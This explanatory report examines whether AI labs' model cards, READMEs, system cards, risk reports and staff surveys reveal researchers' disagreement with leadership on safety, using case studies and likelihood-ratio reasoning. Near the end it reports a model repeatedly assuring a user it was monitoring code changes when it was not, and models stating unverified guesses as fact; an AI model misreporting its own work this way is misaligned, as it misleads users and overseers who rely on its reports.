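# What AI labs' public documents and staff statements reveal about internal disagreement on safety

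## Which documents labs publish, and how disagreement could show in them

Companies that build advanced AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, publish a lot about how safe their models are. Some of it appears under the company's name, as model documentation or risk reports. Researchers at these companies also publish papers, and current or recently departed employees sometimes post warnings or resignation letters. Journalists, legislators and outside safety researchers read all of this partly to find out whether the companies' researchers agree with leadership, meaning the executives and board members who decide on training, release and safety commitments. Dissent here means a researcher's disagreement with a leadership decision or position on safety, and doubts about a measurement alone don't count.

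Whether a document could show disagreement depends first on who drafts it, who can change it, and who it is written for.

### Who writes each kind of source, and for whom

A README is a text file that introduces a code or model repository and explains how to use it. The engineers or researchers who maintain the repository usually write it, and anyone with editing rights can change it, although a company may run its own check before the repository goes public. The code-hosting company GitHub advises maintainers, in *About the repository README file*, to include only what developers need to start using and contributing to the project, so an objection to the release schedule would not normally belong there.

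A model card describes a model's intended uses, tests and limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google at the time, proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted one or two pages for readers ranging from software developers to policymakers and people affected by a model's output. They based the section on out-of-scope uses on warning labels for food and toys, and they accepted that corporations might disclose less than academic groups. The format therefore had room for warnings about use from the start, but only as far as the company was willing to disclose them.

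On Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, a model card is the README file in the model's repository, according to the company's *Model Cards*. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* divides the drafting among three roles. The developer who trained the model supplies the technical parts. A "sociotechnic", a role that includes lawyers, ethicists and sociologists, fills in the bias and the risks. A project organizer states the intended uses and acts as the contact for updates. A lawyer and an engineer can therefore write neighbouring lines of one section. The template has no field for an approver, and the field for the card's authors is optional.

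A system card is the long report on capabilities, safety tests and safeguards that a lab issues with a major model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Meta, which argued that risk arises in the whole system of data, model and product, and that documenting the model alone misses it. OpenAI and Anthropic use the name for the reports that accompany their releases. Google mostly publishes "model cards", and Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve the same purpose, so a document's name doesn't reliably show what kind of document it is. Evaluation and safety teams supply much of the material and outside testers add findings, but the company publishes the result as its own statement to customers, regulators and the press. Staff opinion can still appear as data, as with the staff survey that Anthropic ran for Claude Opus 4.6.

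With risk reports, the periodic documents in which a lab argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose overall, the approval procedure is on record, at least at one company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), or RSP, is its voluntary framework of risk thresholds, safeguards and reports. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and it was still the newest version that Anthropic (2026) listed on its policy page on December 2. Under it the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, in these steps:

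- Internal subject-matter experts assess the risks and write the draft.
- The company collects comments from staff on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and usually from trusted outsiders as well.
- The draft and the comments go to the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release.
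- After approving the report, they pass it, with the internal comments, to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead leans heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create, the Board and the Trust must approve the report themselves.

Staff objections thus have a formal route to the top of the company but not to the public, because the clause on publication covers the report and not the comments. Anthropic can still choose to publish the comments. It did something close to that when Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* together with a review by two named colleagues and another by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviews labs' risk reports.

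Research papers name their authors and are written for other researchers. Employers often want to review a manuscript before publication, on terms that outsiders rarely see. A named author may also disagree with parts of the paper. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper by more than forty authors on independent inspection of AI companies, warns in a footnote that authors other than the corresponding author do not necessarily endorse every claim, and neither does any author's employer. A caveat in a lab's paper may likewise reflect the belief of one author out of twenty, or a peer reviewer's request.

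That leaves statements by current or departing staff, who write alone, address whomever they like and don't need the company's approval. These include resignation statements such as Jacob Coxon's, posts by current employees, and remarks reported second-hand. For example, a commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees describing the RSP in conversation as an explicit commitment. Contracts still affect what people write. Anthropic promises in the RSP not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. That promise doesn't cover confidentiality, so a former employee may be free to call a decision reckless but still be barred from publishing the test result that would prove it.

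### Four readings of one sentence

A hypothetical system card might include the sentence "Our current tests may not be sufficient to rule out serious misuse of this model."

A safety caveat in a system card may reflect dissent, but the same wording could have other origins. An evaluator may have wanted another month of testing, lost the argument, and been given the caveat as a concession. Everyone at the lab may share the scientific uncertainty, since the tests are new and nobody knows how well they predict what attackers will do. A lawyer may have added the caveat so that no customer can later claim the company promised safety. Or leadership may believe it and want it in print, because the chief executive has been telling legislators the same thing for years.

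Labs' statements of uncertainty about their own conclusions are easy to find. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy page that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research. At the time, the RSP called for a fuller argument about the risks from misaligned models for any model that crossed it. Anthropic added that confidently ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". This wording would fit whether or not some staff thought the conclusion was wrong. Likewise, the limitations listed in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) include the heading "Models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe", where "we" refers to the company.

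Some of the most alarming statements come from lab leaders. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI brings serious risks and that developers need to slow down enough to get through the current period safely. An Anthropic researcher who posted the same thing would be agreeing with him, even if the post looked like a leak. It would be dissent if the researcher called for the company to stop development altogether, because Amodei calls a stop or pause both infeasible and undesirable.

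Legal caution is probably the hardest of the four to identify, because lawyers' contributions are unsigned, but the motive for it is clear. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the EU AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act require developers of the largest models to disclose safety risks. A company with this duty has a reason to disclose a risk even if nobody on its staff is worried about it. Voluntary documents are also moving toward legal requirements. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

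Dissent opposes something leadership decided or believes, so a reader has to know leadership's position to recognise it. "The evaluators recommended four more weeks of testing, and the company released on schedule" (also invented) would qualify. The sentence about insufficient tests doesn't qualify because it mentions no decision and no one who opposed one.

### Disagreement is one question, sincerity another

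Evidence of dissent is not enough to show that a company is insincere, meaning unwilling to keep a safety commitment when doing so requires a sacrifice. Readers who find dissent tend to draw that conclusion without separate evidence.

Suppose half the safety team at a lab openly argues that the threshold for a dangerous capability is too high. The lab keeps the threshold but delays a profitable release as soon as a model crosses it. This lab has serious internal disagreement, and it is also sincere. Now suppose the staff at another lab all agree that competition leaves them no choice, and the lab drops its threshold without objection once a rival gets ahead. An outsider looking for dissent would find nothing wrong there. A lab's staff may also agree because the people who disagreed have left.

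A reader also has to know what the company committed to. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public plan for improving its safeguards, as "not hard commitments", so missing one is different from breaking a rule. Costly signals, acts that an insincere company would have to give up a lot to imitate, are better evidence of sincerity than dissent, which is only indirect evidence.

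### How far a signal should move a reader

The likelihood ratio is useful for the first question, whether researchers disagree with leadership. It measures how much more probable a signal is if serious disagreement exists than if it does not. A reader converts a starting probability of serious disagreement into odds, multiplies the odds by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

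All the numbers that follow are invented. Say a reader gives a 30% chance that serious disagreement lies behind a certain release. The odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. The release documents contain a general caveat about the limits of testing. If such caveats appear in 60% of releases with serious disagreement and in 50% of releases without it, the likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2. Then:

odds afterwards = (0.30 / 0.70) × 1.2 ≈ 0.51

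probability afterwards = 0.51 / (1 + 0.51) ≈ 34%

The caveat has moved the reader by four percentage points. The same arithmetic for a resignation in which a researcher names a specific safety decision as the reason comes out very differently:

| Signal (invented figures) | Chance with serious disagreement | Chance without it | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
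| General caveat | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 0.51 | 34% |
| Specific resignation | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 4.29 | 81% |
| No specific resignation | 95% | 99.5% | 0.955 | 0.41 | 29% |

Such a resignation is strong evidence of serious disagreement because it is ten times rarer where there is none. But 95% of releases with serious disagreement also pass without one, so a reader who sees no resignation should lower their estimate of the chance of serious disagreement only from 30% to 29%.

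The result depends heavily on the smaller of the two chances, which is the chance of seeing such a statement when there was no disagreement. People leave jobs for money, for family, out of boredom or to start companies, and many who leave an AI lab say something grave about the future when they go. A statement that gives a specific reason is hard to explain any other way. If a vaguely worded departure turned up in 5% of releases with disagreement and 2.5% of those without, the ratio would be 2, and the reader would put the probability of disagreement at 46% instead of 81%.

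The ratios for several caveats can be multiplied together only if each caveat adds new information. Ten general caveats, each with a ratio of 1.2, would multiply to about 6.2 and raise a reader's estimate from 30% to 73%. But caveats from one template repeat the same information, so ten of them are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. Chae and colleagues examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face and found that safety vocabulary tracked the company that made the model much more closely than it tracked the model's popularity. This is about what we would expect if house style produces the wording.

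Nobody outside the labs can count how many releases involved serious disagreement, so the percentages have to be estimates based on judgment. Even to estimate them roughly, a reader has to consider how often the signal would appear if nothing were wrong, which people excited by a system card usually don't do.

### Publication filters, and why silence is weak evidence

A publication filter is any step that can remove dissent before outsiders see it, such as legal review, redaction, executive approval or a confidentiality clause in a contract. The earliest filter, the researcher's own sense of what belongs in the document, leaves no trace.

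Readers can sometimes see that material has been removed. Anthropic commits to disclosing each redaction in its risk reports and to giving a brief reason where it can, and the table of contents of its February 2026 report lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]". The RSP's stated grounds for redaction are legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. The list is open-ended and does not include disagreement, but a redaction made on one of these grounds can still remove it. For example, an objection to the way the company trained a model may make no sense without a description of the training method, which is a trade secret.

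Other filtering is harmless or even healthy. Anthropic (2025) says in the 2025 pilot report that it made further edits in response to the reviews. When drafters fix a passage that a colleague objected to, the objection doesn't appear in the final version because it has been resolved. Staff who trust an internal channel, such as the anonymous reports of possible breaches that the RSP allows, also have less reason to take a complaint outside the company.

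In a second invented example, staff objections would appear in the published report for 60% of releases with serious disagreement and 2% of those without, if nothing were filtered. A reader who put the probability of serious disagreement at 30% should lower it to 15% on finding no objection. If a filter removes nine in ten objections regardless of merit, those rates fall to 6% and 0.2%, and a reader who finds no objection should lower the estimate only to 29%. An objection that gets through is still equally strong evidence, because the ratio remains 30 to 1, and it should raise the estimate to 93%. A filter that removes pointed objections and lets bland ones through does more harm, because the objections that remain look like the general caveat in the table.

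Labs also often leave things out for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found that technical categories appeared in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), said that Anthropic's August 2026 report left him somewhat more positive about the company, provided it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

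He had some reason to give credit, since the report contains admissions that few companies would volunteer. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in it that these safeguards had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Readers learn from this what went wrong, but not whether anyone on the staff had objected beforehand. US lawmakers had the same problem with a separate set of incidents that year. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked Anthropic for the second time whether anyone at the company or its contractor Irregular had noticed anomalous activity in its test environments before July 23, because the first reply had not addressed the question.

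One provision in the RSP works against the filters by committing Anthropic to show the unredacted risk report to at least 200 employees, who can compare it with the public version and complain if the cuts mislead. A gross omission is harder to keep quiet with that many readers, so silence after publication should be slightly stronger evidence that there wasn't one than it would be at a company where five people had seen the full text. How much stronger depends on what one of the 200 would risk by speaking.

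## Warnings in READMEs and model cards

An engineer with editing rights can usually change a README without the chief executive's approval, which every risk report at Anthropic requires. A researcher could therefore use a README to object in public without resigning. Some READMEs and model cards carry warnings that seem at odds with what the company was selling at the time.

### What the authors of a repository control

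Nothing in a README binds anyone, including a list of uses that the maintainers consider out of scope. Restrictions in the licence can be binding, because the licence sets the terms on which other people may copy and use the model. Chae and colleagues found that about 61% of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face had permissive open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which in their view leave no room for limits on use. Only 21% of the models had a card that referred to an acceptable use policy, a list of things that users may not do with the model.

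An author who dislikes some use of a model can advise against it or try to forbid it. If the author was free to choose, the choice is some evidence of how strong the objection was.

The edit history is also usually public. Repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face use git, which records each set of changes (a "commit") with the account that made it, the date, a short message and the exact lines added and removed. Companies don't publish a comparable record of how they review research papers.

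### Stable Diffusion: a warning that replaced a ban

Stable Diffusion generates images from text. Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, and the company Stability AI supplied the computers, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. When the model became public in August 2022, its README called the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, "research artifacts" and advised in bold type against using them in products or services without further safeguards.

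Stability AI was meanwhile building a business on the model. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the company said the licence allowed commercial use and pointed readers to its image generator, DreamStudio. That October, Stability AI (2022) announced $101 million in funding to develop open models for consumers and businesses.

The README's edit history makes it much less likely that its warning shows researchers contradicting their sponsor, although the README and the funding announcement appear to conflict. *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* (Rombach and Esser, 2022) had limited the model to research and described its training dataset, which contained adult material, as "not fit for product use" without further safeguards. The licence also restricted the weights to research. Esser (2022) then replaced that licence with one that permits commercial use and added the bold warning to the README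 in a single commit, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*. He also deleted a statement that the team was already working on a public release with a more permissive licence.

The warning was therefore left over from a ban that one of the model's lead developers had just lifted. Authors who opposed commercial use could have tried to keep the old licence, although outsiders don't know what they had agreed with Stability AI. They used the new licence to forbid some uses, including medical advice and certain uses in law enforcement, but they didn't forbid selling an image generator.

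Stability AI did not clearly go against the advice either, which was conditional. It included a safety classifier in the software by default and asked users to read the model card carefully, though it also told them they could readily adjust the classifier. In November the company published a new version whose README, *Stable Diffusion Version 2* (2022), gave almost the same warning, so by then the warning was plainly the company's own position.

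Ordinary scientific practice is the best explanation for this warning. The authors were reporting known flaws in their data, and had started doing so when only researchers could access the weights. Legal caution may have influenced the wording, since the new licence makes users accountable for what they generate. Dissent is a poor explanation, partly because Esser and Rombach worked elsewhere and did not answer to Stability AI's executives.

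An open quarrel over Stable Diffusion that October was between two companies. Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face, and Stability AI asked the site to take it down as a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, posted the request on the repository's discussion page under the title *Legal issue(s)* and asked both sides to answer in public. Runway's chief executive denied any breach and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation", and Stability AI withdrew the request. Some commenters believed that Stability AI had held the version back to restrict sexual images, which would make it the more cautious of the two companies.

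### CLIP: every deployment out of scope

OpenAI's CLIP, released in January 2021, measures how well text matches an image. Users can turn it into a classifier by listing their own categories, with no further training. OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP, in the slightly modified copy on Hugging Face, puts every deployed use out of scope, "whether commercial or not". It also rules out surveillance and facial recognition, however well the model performs.

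This warning is about as strong as they get in a model card, and OpenAI gave a technical reason for it. Its researchers had used CLIP to sort photographs of faces into categories that included crime-related and non-human animal ones. They found significant disparities by race and gender, which shifted when they constructed the categories differently. A new list of categories would therefore produce a classifier with biases that nobody had measured, which is why the card calls for testing on each specific task.

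Developers deployed CLIP anyway. Stable Diffusion used one version of it to process users' prompts, according to Rombach's card, and the Hugging Face page for that version showed 6.4 million downloads in a month. OpenAI also built on CLIP. Stability AI describes the approach behind OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 as trained to turn CLIP's image embeddings, which are numerical summaries of images, back into pictures.

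This does not show that OpenAI ignored its own researchers. DALL·E 2 came out more than a year after CLIP, so the warning was hardly a protest against it. The card also says that deployment is "currently" out of scope, and its stated objection is to untested and unconstrained deployment. OpenAI was free to do more testing before it built a product, and the CLIP card is not evidence of whether it did enough for DALL·E 2.

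Legal caution could explain the sentence excluding every deployment, but not the explanation about categories. Mitchell and colleagues had also included a section on out-of-scope uses in their proposed standard format, so researchers who had measured a problem and filled in that section honestly would have produced something like this card whether or not they disagreed with anyone. However, OpenAI doesn't seem to have tried hard to show developers the warning. The README for OpenAI's *CLIP* is mostly installation instructions and sample code, and it links to the model card but has no safety warning.

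### Whisper: a warning that hospitals' suppliers passed over

OpenAI published Whisper, a speech recognition model, in 2022. Its model card for a later version, titled *Whisper*, recommends against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts", where transcription errors could do serious damage. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may produce text that nobody spoke. Its researchers hypothesized that this happens because Whisper combines transcribing the audio with predicting the next word. In the same passage, OpenAI calls Whisper potentially quite useful to developers and concedes that nobody can restrict a model to its intended uses after release.

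Two years later, Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported for the Associated Press, in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from Nabla to transcribe conversations with patients. Nabla estimated that the tool had covered 7 million visits. The tool deleted the original audio, so nobody could check a doubtful transcript against the recording. In one study of more than 13,000 clear audio snippets, computer scientists found 187 invented passages. Allison Koenecke of Cornell and Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia judged nearly 40% of the inventions in their own sample to be harmful or concerning. In one transcript, Whisper made up a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

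Nabla and the hospitals went against OpenAI's warning about Whisper, but they had a legal right to. Whisper's Hugging Face page lists the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't ban medical use. OpenAI had built Whisper into some versions of ChatGPT, but Nabla made the hospital tool.

OpenAI's reply to the criticism is the best evidence of what its leadership thought of the warning. A spokesperson told the trade publication Healthcare IT News that the company prohibits certain high-stakes uses of Whisper on its API, the paid service for developers, and that the model card recommends against high-risk uses of the open version (quoted in Fox, *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*). Companies don't normally defend themselves by citing their employees' dissent, so leadership probably didn't see the warning that way. Legal caution is a more plausible motive here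 than for CLIP, because OpenAI later used the warning to defend itself, though that doesn't prove anyone wrote it for that purpose. The researchers also had scientific reasons for the warning, since they knew about the invented text and tried to explain it.

Some disagreement about Whisper became public through the press. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February 2024 over concerns about its direction, told Burke and Schellmann that the problem "seems solvable if the company is willing to prioritize it". He was criticising OpenAI's priorities, not just recommending how people should use the model.

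### Boilerplate and house style

Rombach and Esser note above their section on misuse that they took it from the card for DALL-E Mini, another image generator, and that it applies "in the same way" to theirs. Similarly, someone who adapted Whisper republished OpenAI's *Model Card* for it, including the high-risk warning, as the card for their own version. Readers of that copy can't tell whose opinion "we recommend" expresses.

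Chae and colleagues selected 500 models by downloads as of 11 January 2026 and searched their model cards for safety keywords based on risk categories from NIST, the US standards agency. Nearly all the models (99.6%) had a card, and 75% had fields specifically about safety. Terms related to information security appeared for 288 models, and terms related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers appeared for 256.

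Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how many of these keywords a card contained. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of them, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few. When the researchers converted the text of each card into numbers and grouped similar cards, several of the groups matched particular developers. Counting keywords is crude, since a card can mention bioweapons without reporting any tests, and Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only phrases like "may generate harmful content". But the results are good evidence that developers have their own habits of wording.

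For *AI Transparency Atlas*, three researchers looked for eleven categories of information in 100 Hugging Face cards and graded each as detailed, only mentioned or absent. They summarise the result as safety-critical categories often appearing in under half the cards, but most of the figures in their text are higher. About 65% of the cards covered safety evaluation, and about 60% covered bias and out-of-scope uses. Of the categories with a stated figure, only interpretability, meaning how well people can understand a model's inner workings, fell below half, at about 20%. Many of the entries were superficial. With rates like these, a card with an out-of-scope section is unremarkable, and so is a card without one. (When a major lab publishes a safety report late or not at all, that bears more on its sincerity than on its researchers' opinions.)

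If a lab puts the same warning in every card, the warning is equally likely with and without serious disagreement. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a reader who thought serious disagreement was 30% likely should still think so. Only a change from the lab's usual wording is evidence. For example, a lab that always uses one stock paragraph might add a specific and unusual restriction. If that happened in 6% of releases with serious disagreement and 2% of those without (both figures invented), the ratio would be 3, and the reader should move from 30% to 56%. The 2% has to cover every other reason for a change, such as a new template, a new law, a different author, or a model that really is more dangerous than the last one. Readers need to have seen the lab's earlier cards to do this calculation, because a sentence that is routine for Google might be unusual for Qwen.

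### Reading edit histories

A change in wording is easy to misread even when the full history is public. Whisper's card on Hugging Face, which appears under OpenAI's name, originally had no warning about high-risk uses. ArthurZ, a Hugging Face employee, later added one in a commit that also added passages on invented text and surveillance. The warning was not new, and a new disclaimer at the top of the card said that parts of the text came from OpenAI's original card. A reader comparing the two versions might still wrongly conclude that people at OpenAI had become worried.

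Here the disclaimer provides an explanation, but most commits are less informative. The README for Runway's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* (2022) has several commits from between October and December 2022, nearly all with the message "Update README.md". One is dated 20 October, the month of the dispute with Stability AI. The changed lines would show what the editor did, but not whether anyone had asked for it. Git also doesn't record the drafts and arguments that came before a commit, and people with sufficient permissions can rewrite a repository's history.

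Without the edit history, a reader can only compare copies. One copy of the card for the third large version of Whisper describes the model as "pre-trained", while OpenAI's *whisper-large-v3* has "state-of-the-art" in the same place. The copies don't show who changed the description or why. A more recent example is the Whisper page in Microsoft's model catalogue, *openai-whisper-large*, version 19, last updated in April 2025. In its summary, Microsoft advises using the model "with caution in high-risk domains", whereas OpenAI recommends against such use. Microsoft's wording is considerably softer, but the two companies may have just summarised the risk differently. The current page also doesn't show whether Microsoft ever used the stronger wording.

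There appears to be no documented case of a researcher using a README or model card to oppose the leadership of a frontier lab. This is weak evidence that researchers agree with their leaders, because anyone who protested in a README would have their account name on the commit, and any colleague with editing rights could remove the text within minutes.

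## Staff surveys and risk judgments in system cards

Since May 2025, Anthropic has included results from several staff surveys in its system cards, which lets employees have their opinions published without their names. The questions concern how capable a new model is, not whether leadership should release it, so an alarming answer isn't dissent in itself. But the surveys show in unusual detail how a lab can turn a range of staff opinions into one official conclusion.

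### Why Anthropic asked its staff

The surveys are about AI research. Anthropic worries that a model able to do this research could speed up progress so much that the company's methods for assessing and limiting risk would stop working. Until early 2026, one of the RSP's thresholds was therefore the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic used "rule-out" tests to show that its models were below the threshold. Any model past the threshold should manage these tasks, so a model that fails them must be below it. Passing is much weaker evidence that a model has crossed it, because the tasks are shorter and better defined than a researcher's job. On one set of small research projects, with a pass mark of 0.6, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 in May 2025. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 that November and Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 in February 2026, by which time the tests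 could no longer rule out that a model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic ran its first survey before the tests stopped working. In its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, the company reasoned that building a representative set of research tasks might cost more, and work less well, than measuring how the model affected the company's own research. Four members of technical staff spent more than two hours trying the model on their own work, and none of them believed it could completely automate a junior researcher. Anthropic would treat the survey as evidence that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of the participants believed it could do this and their median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold.

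The survey mattered more for Opus 4.5, which had roughly reached the pass marks on the automated tests. For the model's *System Card* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 18 people, mostly recruited from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. Their median estimate was a productivity gain of 100%. Two of them described the model as a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with substantial caveats, but none of the 18 thought it had crossed the threshold. The conclusions near the front of the card mention only that last finding. The two respondents' view appears about 130 pages later, in the section on the survey.

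### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that its judgment on the threshold rested "primarily" on a staff survey. It surveyed sixteen members of technical staff, this time deliberately including people in general research and infrastructure roles. Heavy users of the model may have work that is unusually easy to automate, so their answers alone could have been misleading.

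The main question was whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Participants were to assume better tooling and scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Eleven said this was unlikely and three said it was likely. The other two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". It explained that several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to the company, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection.

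Some parts of the card report more of this than others. The survey section gives the full split and describes the follow-up. The summary of the autonomy tests gives only the result "0 of 16". The conclusions near the front also say that none of the sixteen thought the model could do the job with current or near-future tooling, although the next paragraph mentions that some respondents thought it already could with sufficiently powerful tooling. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold "as defined".

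Including the split in the summary would have done Anthropic little harm, because it didn't need a unanimous result. Five out of sixteen is 31%, and the median productivity estimate was again 100%, so the first answers would have passed the rule Anthropic used for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. It had no fixed rule this time, and the question was slightly different, but it expected a model past the threshold to get many affirmative answers across most or all of the company's technical areas.

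Crossing the threshold would also have meant little extra work for Anthropic. Opus 4.6 already had the necessary security, and Anthropic was preparing the fuller argument about misalignment that the RSP would have required anyway. Both points make it less likely that anyone set out to change the five people's answers.

### What METR found

For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR received the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material from Anthropic. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person "was clearly answering something different".

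METR concluded that the risk report was inaccurate in saying that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It proposed saying instead that one participant had not answered directly and that the other fifteen, after the follow-up, put the chance that the model met the threshold below 50%. This objection appears only in an appendix to the published review. METR wrote two versions of the review, shared both with Anthropic on 27 April 2026, and published the one that took account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

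METR graded its objections. A "minor" issue was very unlikely to change the risk report's key conclusion. A "significant" one added real uncertainty but left the conclusion standing, as METR judged the inaccurate sentence to do. It rated nothing "critical", the grade for an issue likely to change the conclusion. These objections to the survey itself stayed in the main text:

| Objection to the survey | METR's grade |
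|---|---|
| The lowest available answer covered every probability below 50% | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor |
| Only sixteen people took part | Minor |

The most serious problem is probably that the answer options were too broad. Anthropic would have received the same sixteen answers whether all sixteen participants had put the chance at 2% or at 45%, although 45% is far too high to support a claim that the risk is very low. METR suggested adding a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%, or letting participants write in any percentage.

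METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a follow-up conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries. Even without such pressure, the follow-up could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it, because Anthropic didn't go back to the eleven who answered "unlikely". Some of them may have misread the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold than the real one. Contacting a few of them at random would have helped.

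METR objected to several small cues in the survey's wording. The title referred to "ASL 4", the safety level at issue, and the opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs on whether the model had reached that level. The table with the crucial question had a label about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR didn't think it was inappropriate to tell staff what the survey was for, but it recommended more neutral wording.

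METR based its doubts about staff judgment on its own randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity. The sixteen participants' estimates of their own gains ranged from 30% to 700%. Some of that range could reflect real differences between jobs, but it is still a reason to doubt anyone's forecast of what the model could do with three more months of tooling.

METR also doubted that even good answers to the survey's question could settle the matter. AI systems could write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the research direction. Progress might then speed up enormously without the model fully automating research.

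METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied heavily on outside evidence, including its own tests of the model and months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated any dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original risk report, it would probably have disagreed.

Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could redact sensitive information from this review, and because the review process was still a pilot, it could also veto publication. It made no redactions. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review had never appeared.

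Nothing on record suggests that any of the sixteen employees opposed a decision by leadership, but the survey wasn't designed to detect opposition. None of the questions that Anthropic and METR describe would have recorded whether a participant thought the release was reckless. The employees estimated what the model might do in three months, and at first their answers differed. A broad answer category, follow-up conversations and a one-line summary made them look unanimous. Someone who read only "0 of 16" would think the staff agreed more than they did. If that reader then learned of the original split, they might suspect that opposition had been suppressed, but there is no evidence of that either.

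### Later cards

In its next survey, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic asked 18 people. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance that it would have one after three months of work on the scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that talking to the respondents would lower these numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6, but this time it published them without holding those conversations. That is a clear improvement, because readers can decide for themselves how much to discount the numbers.

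Anthropic described the survey results as consistent with the model not being a replacement. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude Mythos The System Card*, apparently meant to object that they were also consistent with the opposite (a commenter pointed out a stray "not" in the sentence). This is a fair criticism of the wording, since results can be consistent with a claim without doing much to support it. But these results are still some evidence that the model wasn't a replacement. Suppose, using invented figures, that so few people would call the model a replacement in 10% of such surveys if it was one, and in 60% if it wasn't. A reader who began with a 30% chance that the model was a replacement should then lower that to about 7%.

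By this point the survey mattered less to the official judgment. The RSP had a new threshold, which a model would cross if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerated progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic said its main reason for thinking Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold was the company's extensive daily use of the model. The Responsible Scaling Officer had made a qualitative judgment from talking with employees and watching their work. The company admitted that the basis for this judgment was hard to show to outsiders.

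The following month, Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that it had not run a new survey. It reasoned that the earlier conclusion still applied because the model was less capable than Mythos Preview. Instead, it published five examples of the model's failures, taken from problems that people had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 sessions. In one, the model repeatedly assured a user that it was monitoring code changes when it wasn't.

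Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, calls that model the most capable the company had ever trained. The table of contents lists no staff survey, and Anthropic's explanation of its risk judgment doesn't cite one, so readers don't know how many of its researchers think the model could replace a junior colleague. The company relied instead on daily use, examples of failures and several measures of the pace of progress, some of them unpublished. It also counted types of error across 886 uses of the model and found 41 cases in which the model had stated an unverified guess as fact.

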